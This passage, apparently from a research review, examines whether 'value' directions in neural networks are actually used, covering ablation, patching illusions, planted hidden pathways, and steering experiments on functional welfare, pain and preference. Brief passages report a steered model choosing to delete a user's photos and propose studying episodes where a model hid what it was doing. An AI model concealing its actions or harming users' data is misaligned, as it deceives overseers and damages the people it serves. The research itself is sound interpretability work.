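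Xu and colleagues tested some of these alternatives at layer 2. Zeroing coordinates chosen for massive activations left MATH500 accuracy about the same, and the most harmful of four such controls lowered it by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. Size is therefore a less likely explanation at layer 2, but it remains possible at layers 3 to 5. At layer 3, Wanda, which takes activation size into account, lowered accuracy by 27 points without reference to value.

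A closer control would delete other coordinates that are equally large on the same inputs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does this for features tied to single words in a Gemma model, comparing each with random features that have similar activations at the same positions. Deleting the word features did more damage than deleting the random ones, even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so size alone could not explain the effect.

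Matching control neurons only on the size of their output weights is less strict, because a neuron's contribution also depends on how active it is. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies which number a language model prefers when several are equally correct, so a changed pick need not be an error. It matched its 100 control neurons on output weight size but not on activity.

One random deletion is not enough for a comparison, because results vary widely between draws. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that deleting one random set of attention heads in the model Pythia 1B raised a score from 4 to 36 percent. Deleting eight other random sets gave scores from 0.7 to 28 percent, with an average of 8 percent.

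### The shopping network under ablation

Suppose an experimenter avoids all these problems and erases value perfectly. The test can still give a false positive. Offered option A, at (3, 1), and a new option D, at (4, 6), the shopping network picks D for its quality, and D also has the higher value. Removing the value direction (1, 1)/√2 subtracts half of q + c from each number:

A: (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1)

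D: (4, 6) − (5, 5) = (−1, 1)

A now has the higher quality reading, so the network switches to A. The experimenter has removed value and the network has abandoned the better option, exactly as the hypothesis predicts, although the network never computed q + c. Its quality reading has become

q − (q + c)/2 = (q − c)/2

so it now favors options that are good and expensive.

The error doesn't depend on this pair. With quality and cheapness drawn at random as before, the deletion lowers the network's rate of picking the higher-value option from three in four to one in two. The rate falls to chance because swapping quality and cheapness in both options leaves their values unchanged but reverses the network's new preference.

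The controls would not expose the mistake:

- **Random removal.** As with steering, a random direction barely overlaps with quality, so removing one changes almost no choices.
- **Refitted probe.** Only q − c remains, and it is uncorrelated with q + c because the two numbers have equal variance. A new linear probe finds no value.
- **Restoration.** With q + c supplied again, a retrained output layer can add it to q − c and recover twice the quality. The original choices return.

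LEACE would not help either. In this example it subtracts along the same direction as plain projection and differs only by a shift that is the same for both options.

Erasing the ingredients separately does expose the mistake. If the network chose by q + c, it would pick option B, at (2, 4), over A, and deleting cheapness would make it switch to A. The shopping network picks A both before and after the deletion, so it can't have been using cheapness. With a trained network, the experimenter first has to identify the ingredients of value, then find a way to erase one without disturbing the rest.

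## Patching: swapping in the value of another option

Patching can make an option cheaper inside the network by swapping in the hidden state of a product that really is cheaper. However, many studies copy only the part of the state along a candidate direction, and that part can affect the choice in ways the whole state does not.

### Three kinds of patch

Suppose a network compares option A with a rival. The experimenter runs it again with another option in A's place and everything else unchanged, and saves the hidden state at the words for that option. Call this the source run, with state h_s, and the original the base run, with state h_b. A whole-state patch repeats the base run with

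h′ = h_s

at those words. A patch along one direction d, of length 1, uses

h′ = h_b + (d·h_s − d·h_b) d

The patched state has the source's reading along d and the base's reading in every direction perpendicular to d. To patch along several mutually perpendicular directions, the experimenter adds one such term for each.

The direction d can come from a probe or a difference of averages, or it can be learned. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. DAS starts with a small hypothesized causal model, here "give each option a value and pick the higher one". For each pair of runs, this model predicts which option the network should pick if A had the source option's value. Gradient descent then adjusts d, with the network's weights fixed, to make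 the patched network pick that option. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the patched network picks the predicted option. DAS optimizes d only for the choices it produces, regardless of how the network arrives at them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching every position of a layer, or just the last state before the output, has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Such a patch measures how much the new option affects the network's output, but not where the network stores the relevant information. Patching only one option's words, in a middle layer, is more informative.

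### Choosing the pairs

A whole-state patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs, so the choice of pairs largely determines what a result means.

Some pairs should keep the option's description and change its value. A tent is worth more to a buyer who is about to go camping than to one who never leaves the city, and a grid cell is worth more when the goal is next to it. If the network stores value at the option's words, copying the state there from the camper's run into the city buyer's run should make it pick the tent more often. In most language models, the state at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so the prompt has to mention the buyer before the tent.

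Other pairs should change the description but keep the value. Options (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both worth 4, so swapping one for the other shouldn't affect a network that chooses by value. The shopping network fails this test. Against a rival at (2, 1) it picks (3, 1), but after the swap it picks the rival, because quality has dropped from 3 to 1. The experimenter has to take the values from a source outside the network, such as prices or rewards. If the network's own choices define value, two options of equal value are two options it is equally likely to pick, so the network will pass the test.

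Pairs can also differ in unintended ways. In a subject–verb agreement benchmark that Tanyel and Ayvaz used, the source sentence often had a different noun as well as a different number, such as "senators" in place of "minister". They built new pairs that changed only the number, and confirmed that changing only the noun had no effect on average. In a study of value, the better options might have longer descriptions, so the experimenter would need a similar check.

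### The shopping network under patching

Option A, at (3, 1), faces a rival at (4, 2). The network picks the rival for its quality. The source option, at (3, 5), is worth 8, more than the rival's 6.

A whole-state patch changes A's state to (3, 5). A network that chose by value would switch to A. The shopping network stays with the rival because A's quality is still 3, against the rival's 4, so the test correctly shows that it doesn't choose by value.

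Patching along the value direction, (1, 1)/√2, gives the wrong one. The source and base states differ by (0, 4), so their readings along the direction differ by 4/√2, and the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

A's state becomes (5, 3). Its decoded value is 8, as intended, but the patch has turned half of the extra cheapness into quality. A's quality is now 5, and the network picks it.

The whole-state patch doesn't do this because it also includes the rest of the difference:

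(0, 4) = (2, 2) + (−2, 2)

The second term lowers quality by the 2 units that the first term added. Copying only the value part leaves out this correction.

### An effect through a coordinate that is always zero

A patch can also change the output through a part of the network that has no role in normal runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. They call the first coordinate disconnected because the output ignores it, and the second dormant because it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third coordinate carries x to the output.

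Suppose the experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The states (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) have readings that differ by 4/√2, so the patched state is

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the full effect of changing the input, yet the third coordinate still holds 1. The direction picks up the difference between the runs from a coordinate that the output ignores and passes it to one that never varies.

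Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model finds it partly by tracking whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that encodes this position, and patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They tried both the main hidden state and the inside of the MLP, a block in each layer that processes every token separately. The MLP expands the state to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on later layers.

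| Location | Patch | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | The component of it that later layers read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP | Whole state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Main hidden state | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Main hidden state | The component of it that later layers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Main hidden state | Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

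A reduction of more than 100 percent means the wrong name is ahead on average. In the MLP, patching along the learned direction removed almost half the lead, but copying the whole state slightly increased it. Removing the component that later layers ignore also eliminated most of the direction's effect. In the main hidden state, the three patches had roughly the same effect. There, the researchers defined "the component that later layers read" using only the three attention heads that do most of this task. They could even find a stronger direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

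### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the test and the evidence. They challenge the test with the tiny network, where both sides accept (0, 0, 1) as the faithful direction. Patching with only the component of this direction that the output reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps 20 percent of the effect, so the faithful direction fails the test.

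The same calculation gives 40 percent for the illusory direction, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. But these results depend on leaving each component at its reduced length. Scaled to length 1, the component is (0, 2, 1)/√5 for both directions, and patching along it keeps the full effect of both. (Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the faithful direction look worse.) With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network whose output is a single number. It can be more informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 numbers.

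Wu and colleagues consider a direction that changes 4.2 percent of predictions a failure to find anything. Their own search changed about 4 percent of predictions in the MLP and 70 percent in the main hidden state. They also point out that a drop in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half its lead. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that a model often spreads a signal over several components, so one component can matter without changing the prediction on its own.

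In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues made a larger model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer, and would probably not work on new facts.

These are good reasons to doubt how strong the MLP effect was, but they don't explain why patching the whole MLP state had no such effect. Wu and colleagues regard directions like this as real facts about distributed representations, which a good method should find. That view is reasonable for a study of what a network could do, but the whole-state result matters more for a claim about what it naturally uses, since patching the whole state transfers everything that the MLP passes on when the order of the names changes.

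### States that no input produces

Combining parts of two states can create a state that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If natural states fill a circle of radius r, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but taking the nonzero coordinate from each gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the center. They found such departures in all three common methods they measured, including DAS.

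Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. Makelov's tiny network has both kinds. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the faithful direction gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces this state, but it is harmless because the mismatched coordinate doesn't affect the output. The state (3, 2, 1) is pernicious because it activates the dormant coordinate.

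Their example is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. When they add the average difference between the classes to two inputs of class B, the network assigns both to A. For one of the two, the entire score for A comes from a unit that no natural input activates. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state produces A in one context and a third class, C, in another where C would not normally appear. A patch that looks successful can therefore behave differently in untested contexts.

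To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that pulls patched states toward averages of natural states that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can at least identify the pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and disabling the pathways showed which interventions had depended on them. The interventions were meant to make a model switch between "he" and "she", or between a singular and a plural verb.

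On the pronoun task, two measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at picking out successes that relied on a planted pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. These successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway may need only a small change to the state, while the model's own mechanism often needs a large one.

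Their alternative keeps every MLP neuron in the later layers inside the range seen when ordinary inputs lead to that output, then checks how much weaker the decision becomes. This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges. In the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 for pathways that kept every neuron within its range and made only the combination unusual. First mapping the later states onto natural combinations helped in several cases, but no method was reliable on Qwen2.5-7B's pronouns.

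In the unmodified models, the same method found that at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. For a less common form of DAS that had to avoid the main directions in the hidden state, it flagged 49 of 154 successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. With planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 percent of the cases that drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 percent of the others. Hidden pathways that keep neurons within their usual ranges could therefore be common in unmodified models and go unnoticed.

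None of these checks would help with the shopping network. A real product could have quality 5 and cheapness 3, so the patched state (5, 3) is natural, and the network processes it normally. But the patched state describes a better product than the source option.

### How the training objective inflates an effect

Training DAS seems to select for such shortcuts. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on pronouns depended mainly on those pathways. On verbs, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to three-quarters in one Qwen setting. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share on pronouns in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5 percent, and lowered DAS's success rate only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent.

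Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state even without a hidden pathway. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the states, and let w be the gradient of the choice margin, which lists how much the margin changes per unit change in each coordinate. If the effects are roughly linear,

effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of the part along d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

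Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the others push the margin back. For a single pair, the largest effect that any direction can have is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

which the direction halfway between w and Δ achieves.

In the shopping example, Δ is (0, 4) and w is (1, 0), because only quality affects the choice. Patching the whole state has an effect of 0, while patching the best single direction has an effect of 2. That direction is (1, 1)/√2, halfway between cheapness and quality, which is the value direction. If an experimenter trained DAS to make the cheaper option win, using pairs that differ only in cheapness, it would find exactly the direction that the hypothesis predicts, even though the network ignores cheapness.

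Trained models show the same inflation. Tanyel and Ayvaz first used DAS on the last state before the output, in 14 models. The usual objective trains DAS to make the source's answer more probable. In 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could have a larger effect than the whole state, DAS's direction did, and its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed the objective to match the whole state's effect, the direction's effect was typically within 3 percent of the whole state's. The inflation persisted on new sentences of the same kind but often disappeared on sentences with a different construction.

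They then trained DAS throughout six smaller models. Its effect was larger than that of patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, but most of these DAS effects were small. About 58 percent of the total excess came from changes in which positions the attention heads read from. A learned direction can increase attention to a position even when the whole-state patch leaves that attention unchanged.

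If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the excess doesn't prove that the direction is spurious, but it isn't extra evidence that the model uses it either. Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in GPT-2's main hidden state that had an effect of 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole state, and they had other evidence that the model used it. For example, the direction was close to the one that the relevant attention heads read, with a cosine of 0.78.

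### Steering and paired swaps on the same features

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, compared steering with patching on features that other researchers had published. Two come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, one of these features is more active for films, songs, cities and athletes that the model knows little about, and steering along it makes the model decline to answer.

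Che and Li reproduced this result. On 400 questions about unfamiliar names, steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent. But it also pushed the feature beyond any value it had without steering. In a more controlled test, they set the feature only at the last word of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the value that steering reaches raised the share by 12 points.

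They then paired 148 questions about familiar names with similar questions about unfamiliar ones. The model declined the unfamiliar questions 27.7 points more often. Installation copies a feature's value from the unfamiliar question into the familiar one, and removal copies it the other way. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the natural difference. It also covers directions computed as differences between average hidden states, and a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model.

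| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-name feature, Gemma | 12 | 7 |
| Familiar-name feature, Gemma | 5 | 20 |
| Difference of averages, Gemma | 27 | 61 |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 89 | 7 |
| Agreement features, Pythia | 95 | 95 |

None of the four results for the individual Gemma features was clearly different from zero, so a feature that more than doubled the rate of declining when steered accounted for little of the ordinary difference. Paired swaps can detect a strong effect, as they did for the agreement features. That result depends partly on how the experimenter writes the values into the hidden state, since another way of setting the same features lowered installation from 95 to 80 percent.

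The Llama direction shows why both swaps are necessary. Copying in the unfamiliar value almost reproduced the model's usual behavior, but copying in the familiar value hardly changed it. Llama may hold the same information elsewhere, or later layers may compensate. Installing a value is therefore evidence that the direction can control behavior at natural strengths, while removing one comes closer to testing whether the model normally uses the direction.

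Che and Li also compared copying part of the model's state with copying all of it. The model answers more accurately about "Battlefield Play4Free" than about "BFP4F", a rare name for the same game. Over 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole state at the name from the common-name question to the rare-name one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the information was at that position. But copying only the familiar-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so that feature didn't carry the information.

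### Checking a value patch

The same comparison shows that the shopping network doesn't choose by the decoded value, if the experimenter tests each ingredient of value separately. Each row below gives the change in A's score when a different source option is patched into A, which is at (3, 1). The network chooses by comparing this score with the other option's.

| Source option | Change in value | Shopping network, whole state | Shopping network, value direction | Network that chooses by value, either patch |
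|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| (3, 5) | +4 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

If the network chose by q + c, the value direction would account for the whole effect in every row. But in the shopping network, the two patches give different results in every row.

Averaging over pairs can hide the difference between the two kinds of patch. Suppose one source option adds 2 to quality and another adds 2 to cheapness. Patching the whole state changes the shopping network's score by 2 for the first option and 0 for the second, while patching along the value direction changes it by 1 for each. Both kinds of patch average 1, so patching along the value direction appears to have the same effect as patching the whole state.

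Makelov's tiny network passes even the separate comparisons because, for every x, patching the illusory direction has the same effect as patching the whole state. The experimenter has to compare each coordinate of the patched state with normal runs to notice that the second is 2 when it should be 0. In a large network, though, dormant directions seldom line up with single coordinates. Inside an MLP, the experimenter can instead repeat the patch without the component that has no effect on later layers.

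Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching a learned direction alongside the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. They measure the whole-state effect both alone and together with one other part of the input, since a location may matter only in combination. If patching the direction has an effect but patching the whole state does not, they advise against taking the direction as evidence that the network uses that location. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed.

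The experimenter should compare how much each patch changes the choice margin between named options, because a patch can shift a predicted value without changing the choice, as happened with the pin direction in the chess network. If even patching the whole state doesn't change that margin, the network may still choose by value. It may have read the option's words in an earlier layer, or it may compute the value only at the end of the prompt, so the experimenter should repeat the patch at other layers and positions.

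## Whether the direction that moves choices is value

A direction can affect a model's choices and still be mislabelled as value. The options a model rates highly also tend to be ones it approves of, is confident about, is willing to carry out or has read something good about. A direction that encodes any of these properties will usually correlate with value, and will change choices when an experimenter pushes along it. To distinguish value from these other properties, researchers need cases in which they should give different readings.

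### The functional welfare axis

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models to move around a maze of emoji. They picked emoji with little emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a rolodex, then rewarded the models for reaching one kind of tile and punished them for reaching another. For each kind, they averaged the hidden states on moves that led to it and subtracted the average for other moves. The resulting reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

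Outside the maze, steering with the punishment vector made models report negative states, backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Readings along the axis were also higher for correct answers to mathematics questions than for incorrect ones, even among answers given with similar confidence. The effects persisted after the rewarded and punished emoji were swapped, and the vectors also affected models that had no exposure to the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training made use of an existing estimate of "how well or badly the system is doing, relative to its goals". They call this estimate functional welfare and make no claim about experience.

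Such an estimate is closer to a state value than an action value, so it can't rank options unless the model applies it to each one. The forum post *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* raises the separate problem that the axis combines the model's monitoring of its own success with its reactions to failure. Steering upward might reduce refusals by making the model treat a failed attempt as a success.

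### Four kinds of evidence for a label

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed the tests in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* from psychology. A psychologist who designs an anxiety questionnaire has to show that it measures anxiety and not something that accompanies anxiety, a requirement called construct validity.

| Kind of evidence | What it requires if a direction encodes the value of an outcome |
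|---|---|
| Convergent | The reading is the same however the text expresses the outcome |
| Discriminant | The reading ignores changes that are irrelevant to value |
| Nomological | The reading is related to other quantities, such as future reward, as value should be |
| Causal | The network's undisturbed choices depend on the direction |

It is easy to agree that some changes, such as a change of topic, are irrelevant to value. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) gives a model matched good-news and bad-news prompts to check that it responds to more than their topic. It is harder to say whether an outcome's value should change with how the model learned about it, and the main result of Li and colleagues depends on the answer.

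### Announced and unannounced winds

In the experiment, a language model makes 15 moves in an 11-by-11 maze described in text. Partway through, a wind carries it to a tile that adds or subtracts 15 points. In half the runs, an announcement three moves earlier states whether the tile will add or subtract points. The model can't avoid the tile, so an announced run and its matching unannounced run have the same outcome and differ only in the announcement.

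In one version, the model then gets a receipt that states the score change, either as a number (+15 or −15) or as a sentence. Every model could correctly say whether its score had gone up or down. The researchers took the difference between average hidden states after good and bad winds as the candidate direction, and tested it on new mazes. Its score is the chance that a good outcome reads higher than a bad one, so 0.5 is guessing. To measure how well a direction transfers, they computed

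share kept = (score in the new condition − 0.5) / (score in the original condition − 0.5)

| Model | Numbers → sentences, both unannounced | Share kept | Announced → unannounced, both with numbers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.670 → 0.648 | 0.87 | 0.830 → 0.580 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 → 0.667 | 0.87 | 0.827 → 0.598 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.579 → 0.626 | 1.61 | 0.751 → 0.584 | 0.34 |
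| GPT-oss-20B | 0.942 → 0.930 | 0.97 | 0.886 → 0.711 | 0.55 |

The direction transferred well from numbers to sentences, although three of the models had little signal to begin with. It transferred less consistently from sentences to numbers, with shares of 0.37 to 0.88, and much worse from announced to unannounced histories. With sentences as receipts, the shares for history were 0.25 to 0.71.

The failure is somewhat smaller than the history figures suggest, because unannounced outcomes were harder to decode in most of the models. In Qwen3-4B, even a direction fitted to unannounced runs scored only 0.67, so the direction from announced runs was unlikely to score 0.83 there. The direction from announced runs captured about half as much signal as one fitted to unannounced runs in both Qwen models and GPT-oss, and just as much in Gemma. GPT-oss gives the clearest evidence of a real difference,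 because the direction from announced runs missed about half the signal even though unannounced outcomes were easier to decode than announced ones in that model.

### Swapping the announcement

To find out what the reading depended on, Li and colleagues edited transcripts of announced runs in Qwen3-4B. They replaced the announcement in a good run with the one from its bad twin, and the reverse, and kept all the moves the same. If D₀ is the average gap between good and bad readings before the swap and D₁ is the gap after it, then

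flipped fraction = 1 − D₁/D₀

A value of 1 means the gap has disappeared, and 2 means it has fully reversed. One move after the wind, swapping the announcements gave 1.09, and swapping the reports of where the wind had carried the model gave 0.18. In one pair of runs, swapping the announcements changed the gap from 16.5 to −5.1, but swapping the reports reduced it only to 14.9.

The direction seems to store a remembered cue, but it could encode the outcome's value and still depend on the announcement, because nothing else in these transcripts indicated whether the outcome was good or bad. They had no receipts, and the landing report gave only coordinates. Repeating the swap with a receipt in the transcript would distinguish the two readings. The transfer test doesn't have this weakness, because both histories included a receipt.

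### Injection, removal and moves that cannot matter

A bad announcement shifted Qwen3-4B's hidden state along the direction by about 3.4 units. When the researchers added the same shift to runs without an announcement, 3.8 percent of moves changed, compared with at most 1 percent for each of eight random directions. A shift as large as the one an announcement causes is therefore enough to change some moves, but the bad announcement changed about 41 percent, more than ten times as many.

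Removing the direction barely changed the response to the announcement. Runs with good and bad announcements differed on 31.3 percent of the moves before the wind without the removal, and on 30.3 percent with it. Removing directions at three layers reduced the difference between the two sets of move probabilities by only 2 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction can control the model, but that the announcement's ordinary effect doesn't substantially depend on it at the layers they tested. They removed it only at the last word before each move, so the model could still have recovered the information from earlier words.

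The design also limits what the removal can show about whether the model chooses by value. The wind comes whatever the model does, and the model can't reach a scoring tile before then. All the moves before the wind lead to the same total score, so the wind's 15 points cancel when the moves are compared. If the model ranked its moves correctly by future reward, the announcement wouldn't change the ranking. The response that survived the removal may be a futile attempt to avoid the bad tile, or a habit of moving differently after bad news. The test would be better if the model could escape the wind.

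### Before and after maze training

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in mazes with the procedure that Han and colleagues had used, and repeated the tests.

| Test in Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share kept from numbers to sentences | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Share kept from announced to unannounced runs | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Flipped fraction when announcements are swapped | 1.09 | 0.70 |
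| Direction's share of the explained variation in future return | 3% | 38% |
| Weakening of the announcement's effect by removal at three layers | 2% | 19% |
| Moves changed by injection at natural strength | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The fourth row shows how much the direction adds to a prediction of future return based on surprise, position, turn and progress. The researchers had decided in advance that 10 percent would count as substantial. The trained model reached that threshold, but none of the four untrained models did. The trained model's full prediction still explained only 26 percent of the variation in return, including about 10 percentage points from the direction.

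Training made the model depend more on the direction in natural use, but injection then changed fewer of its moves, apparently because the model had become more decisive. An experimenter who had tried only injection would have concluded that the direction mattered less after training.

These changes come from one training run. A second run, with a smaller batch and a slower schedule, raised the direction's share of the explained variation to only 9 percent. In the first run, the direction became more like value, but the reading still depended on the announcement, so the direction was not independent of history.

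### Whether value should depend on expectation

Li and colleagues reject only the claim that the direction measures the value of the realised outcome regardless of what came before. Several quantities that people call value depend on history. The table shows how much each should differ between a good and a bad wind, ignoring discounting and all other rewards.

| Quantity | When the announcement arrives | After an announced wind | After an unannounced wind |
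|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected reward still to come | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise (reward compared with expectation) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Memory of the announcement | differs | differs | same |

State value is in the second row, so it no longer includes the wind's points once the model has received them. In Qwen3-4B, the direction scored about 0.77 between the announcement and the wind, 0.83 after an announced wind and 0.58 after an unannounced one. The first figure comes from runs without receipts. No single row predicts a difference in all three places, but a mixture of the reward received and the remembered announcement would.

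Some evidence also suggests that the direction tracks expected reward. In three of the four untrained models, the gap between good and bad readings grew as an announced wind approached, as expected if distant rewards count for less. A discount curve with γ = 0.95 fitted better than a constant gap. But in Gemma the gap shrank, and after maze training the growth disappeared, even though the direction now predicted future return better.

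The case for a reading that depends on expectation comes partly from neuroscience, where dopamine neurons have been found to respond to the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Appraisal theories of emotion hold that a response depends on how a person interprets an event. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that in humans the same emotion produces different patterns of activation in different contexts, so a change in the reading wouldn't disqualify a direction as an emotion. But surprise alone fits the maze results poorly, because it predicts little difference after an announced wind, and three of the four models showed their clearest difference there.

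The stricter standard seems right for a claim about choice. If two models have the same score, are on the same tile, and represent these facts, a given move leads to the same future rewards for both. Any remaining difference between their readings may reflect disappointment or relief, but it shouldn't affect which move is better.

### Reversing the question

Another test is to ask the model for the worse option instead of the better one. A direction that encodes value should then have the opposite effect on the model's choice, while one that only draws attention to an option should still push the model toward that option.

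In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models along a direction for pain and had them press one of two buttons. The steered 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete the user's photos instead of turning on a lamp 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent without steering and 8 percent with random directions. It answered factual questions as accurately as before. When the choice was between relief and a switch that did nothing, the steered model pressed the relief button less often than the unsteered one (56 versus 86 percent). This is evidence against the explanation that the model was in something like pain and sought relief, though an earlier version of the paper had "Act to Relieve It" in its title.

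Tagliabue and colleagues also asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52 percent of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button for both questions. It never swapped the two answers, as it would have if steering had reversed its values. The researchers therefore don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

A direction in another study passed the same kind of test. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models describe visits to two zones with meaningless names. The models then reread these descriptions while being steered toward positive or negative feeling, but only during the text about one zone. When later asked without steering where to continue, five of seven models favored the zone paired with positive steering, although the text was identical in every run. The effect reversed in all five when the models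 were asked which zone to avoid.

The effect was about as strong when the text described visits by someone called Maya, and it carried over to the models' predictions for a third person who had visited neither zone. This counts against the idea that the models remembered a feeling of their own. It fits well with the direction representing an option's value, since a place's value doesn't depend on who went there. The experiment shows that the direction can control choices, but not that the models normally use it to choose.

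### Approval, willingness and the situation

Gilg and colleagues have to rule out the possibility that their preference vector represents approval or compliance instead. The vector's readings change with the persona a prompt asks for, which is expected if the persona's preferences change, but might also happen if the vector measures obedience to the prompt. Steering with the vector could make the model choose a task that its persona prompt opposed, which is evidence against the obedience explanation.

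Willingness is harder to rule out, because the same direction can override the model's refusal of harmful requests. The probe also separates true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, which suggests something like agreement. The paper cites a similar direction in a Qwen model, the "Valence-Assent Axis", which other researchers used to control judgments of value, sentiment and truth. Asking the model which of two tasks it would rather skip would help separate preference from willingness, because steering should have the opposite effect on that choice only if the direction encodes preference.

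*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes a broader rival explanation. Researchers find emotion vectors from stories about emotions, so the vectors may reflect the situations that usually accompany those emotions, such as running out of options. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with how intense the emotion is, but only at −0.14 to 0.22 with how positive it is. That would be odd if the readings mainly measured how good the task was. This account is weak because "situation" can cover almost anything after the fact. Peiris proposes testing it by taking emotion readings during episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. If features for concealment were active while the emotion readings stayed flat, the emotion vectors would not capture something important about the situation.

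### From fork detector to grader of knight moves

Work on Maia-3, a chess transformer trained to imitate human players, shows how an irrelevant change can reveal that a component has been mislabeled. The researchers began with forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. In 100 positions with a knight fork, ablating one attention head lowered the forking move's score by 2.78 on average. Ablating any other head in the same layer changed the score by no more than 0.14, so the researchers took the first head for a fork detector.

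They then tried pawn forks. If the head detected forks, the type of piece should hardly have mattered, but ablating it raised the forking move's score by an average of 0.10 across 250 positions. The head responds to knight moves in general. In the table, a negative number means that the head normally raises the move's score, and a positive number means that it normally lowers it.

| Knight move | Average change in the move's score after ablation |
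|---|---|
| Good, makes a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good, makes no threat | −0.30 |
| Bad, makes a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, makes no threat | +0.78 |

The researchers now describe the head as grading knight moves and, above all, discouraging pointless ones. That is much closer to computing an action value than detecting forks would be, because the head promotes some moves and suppresses others according to how good they are.

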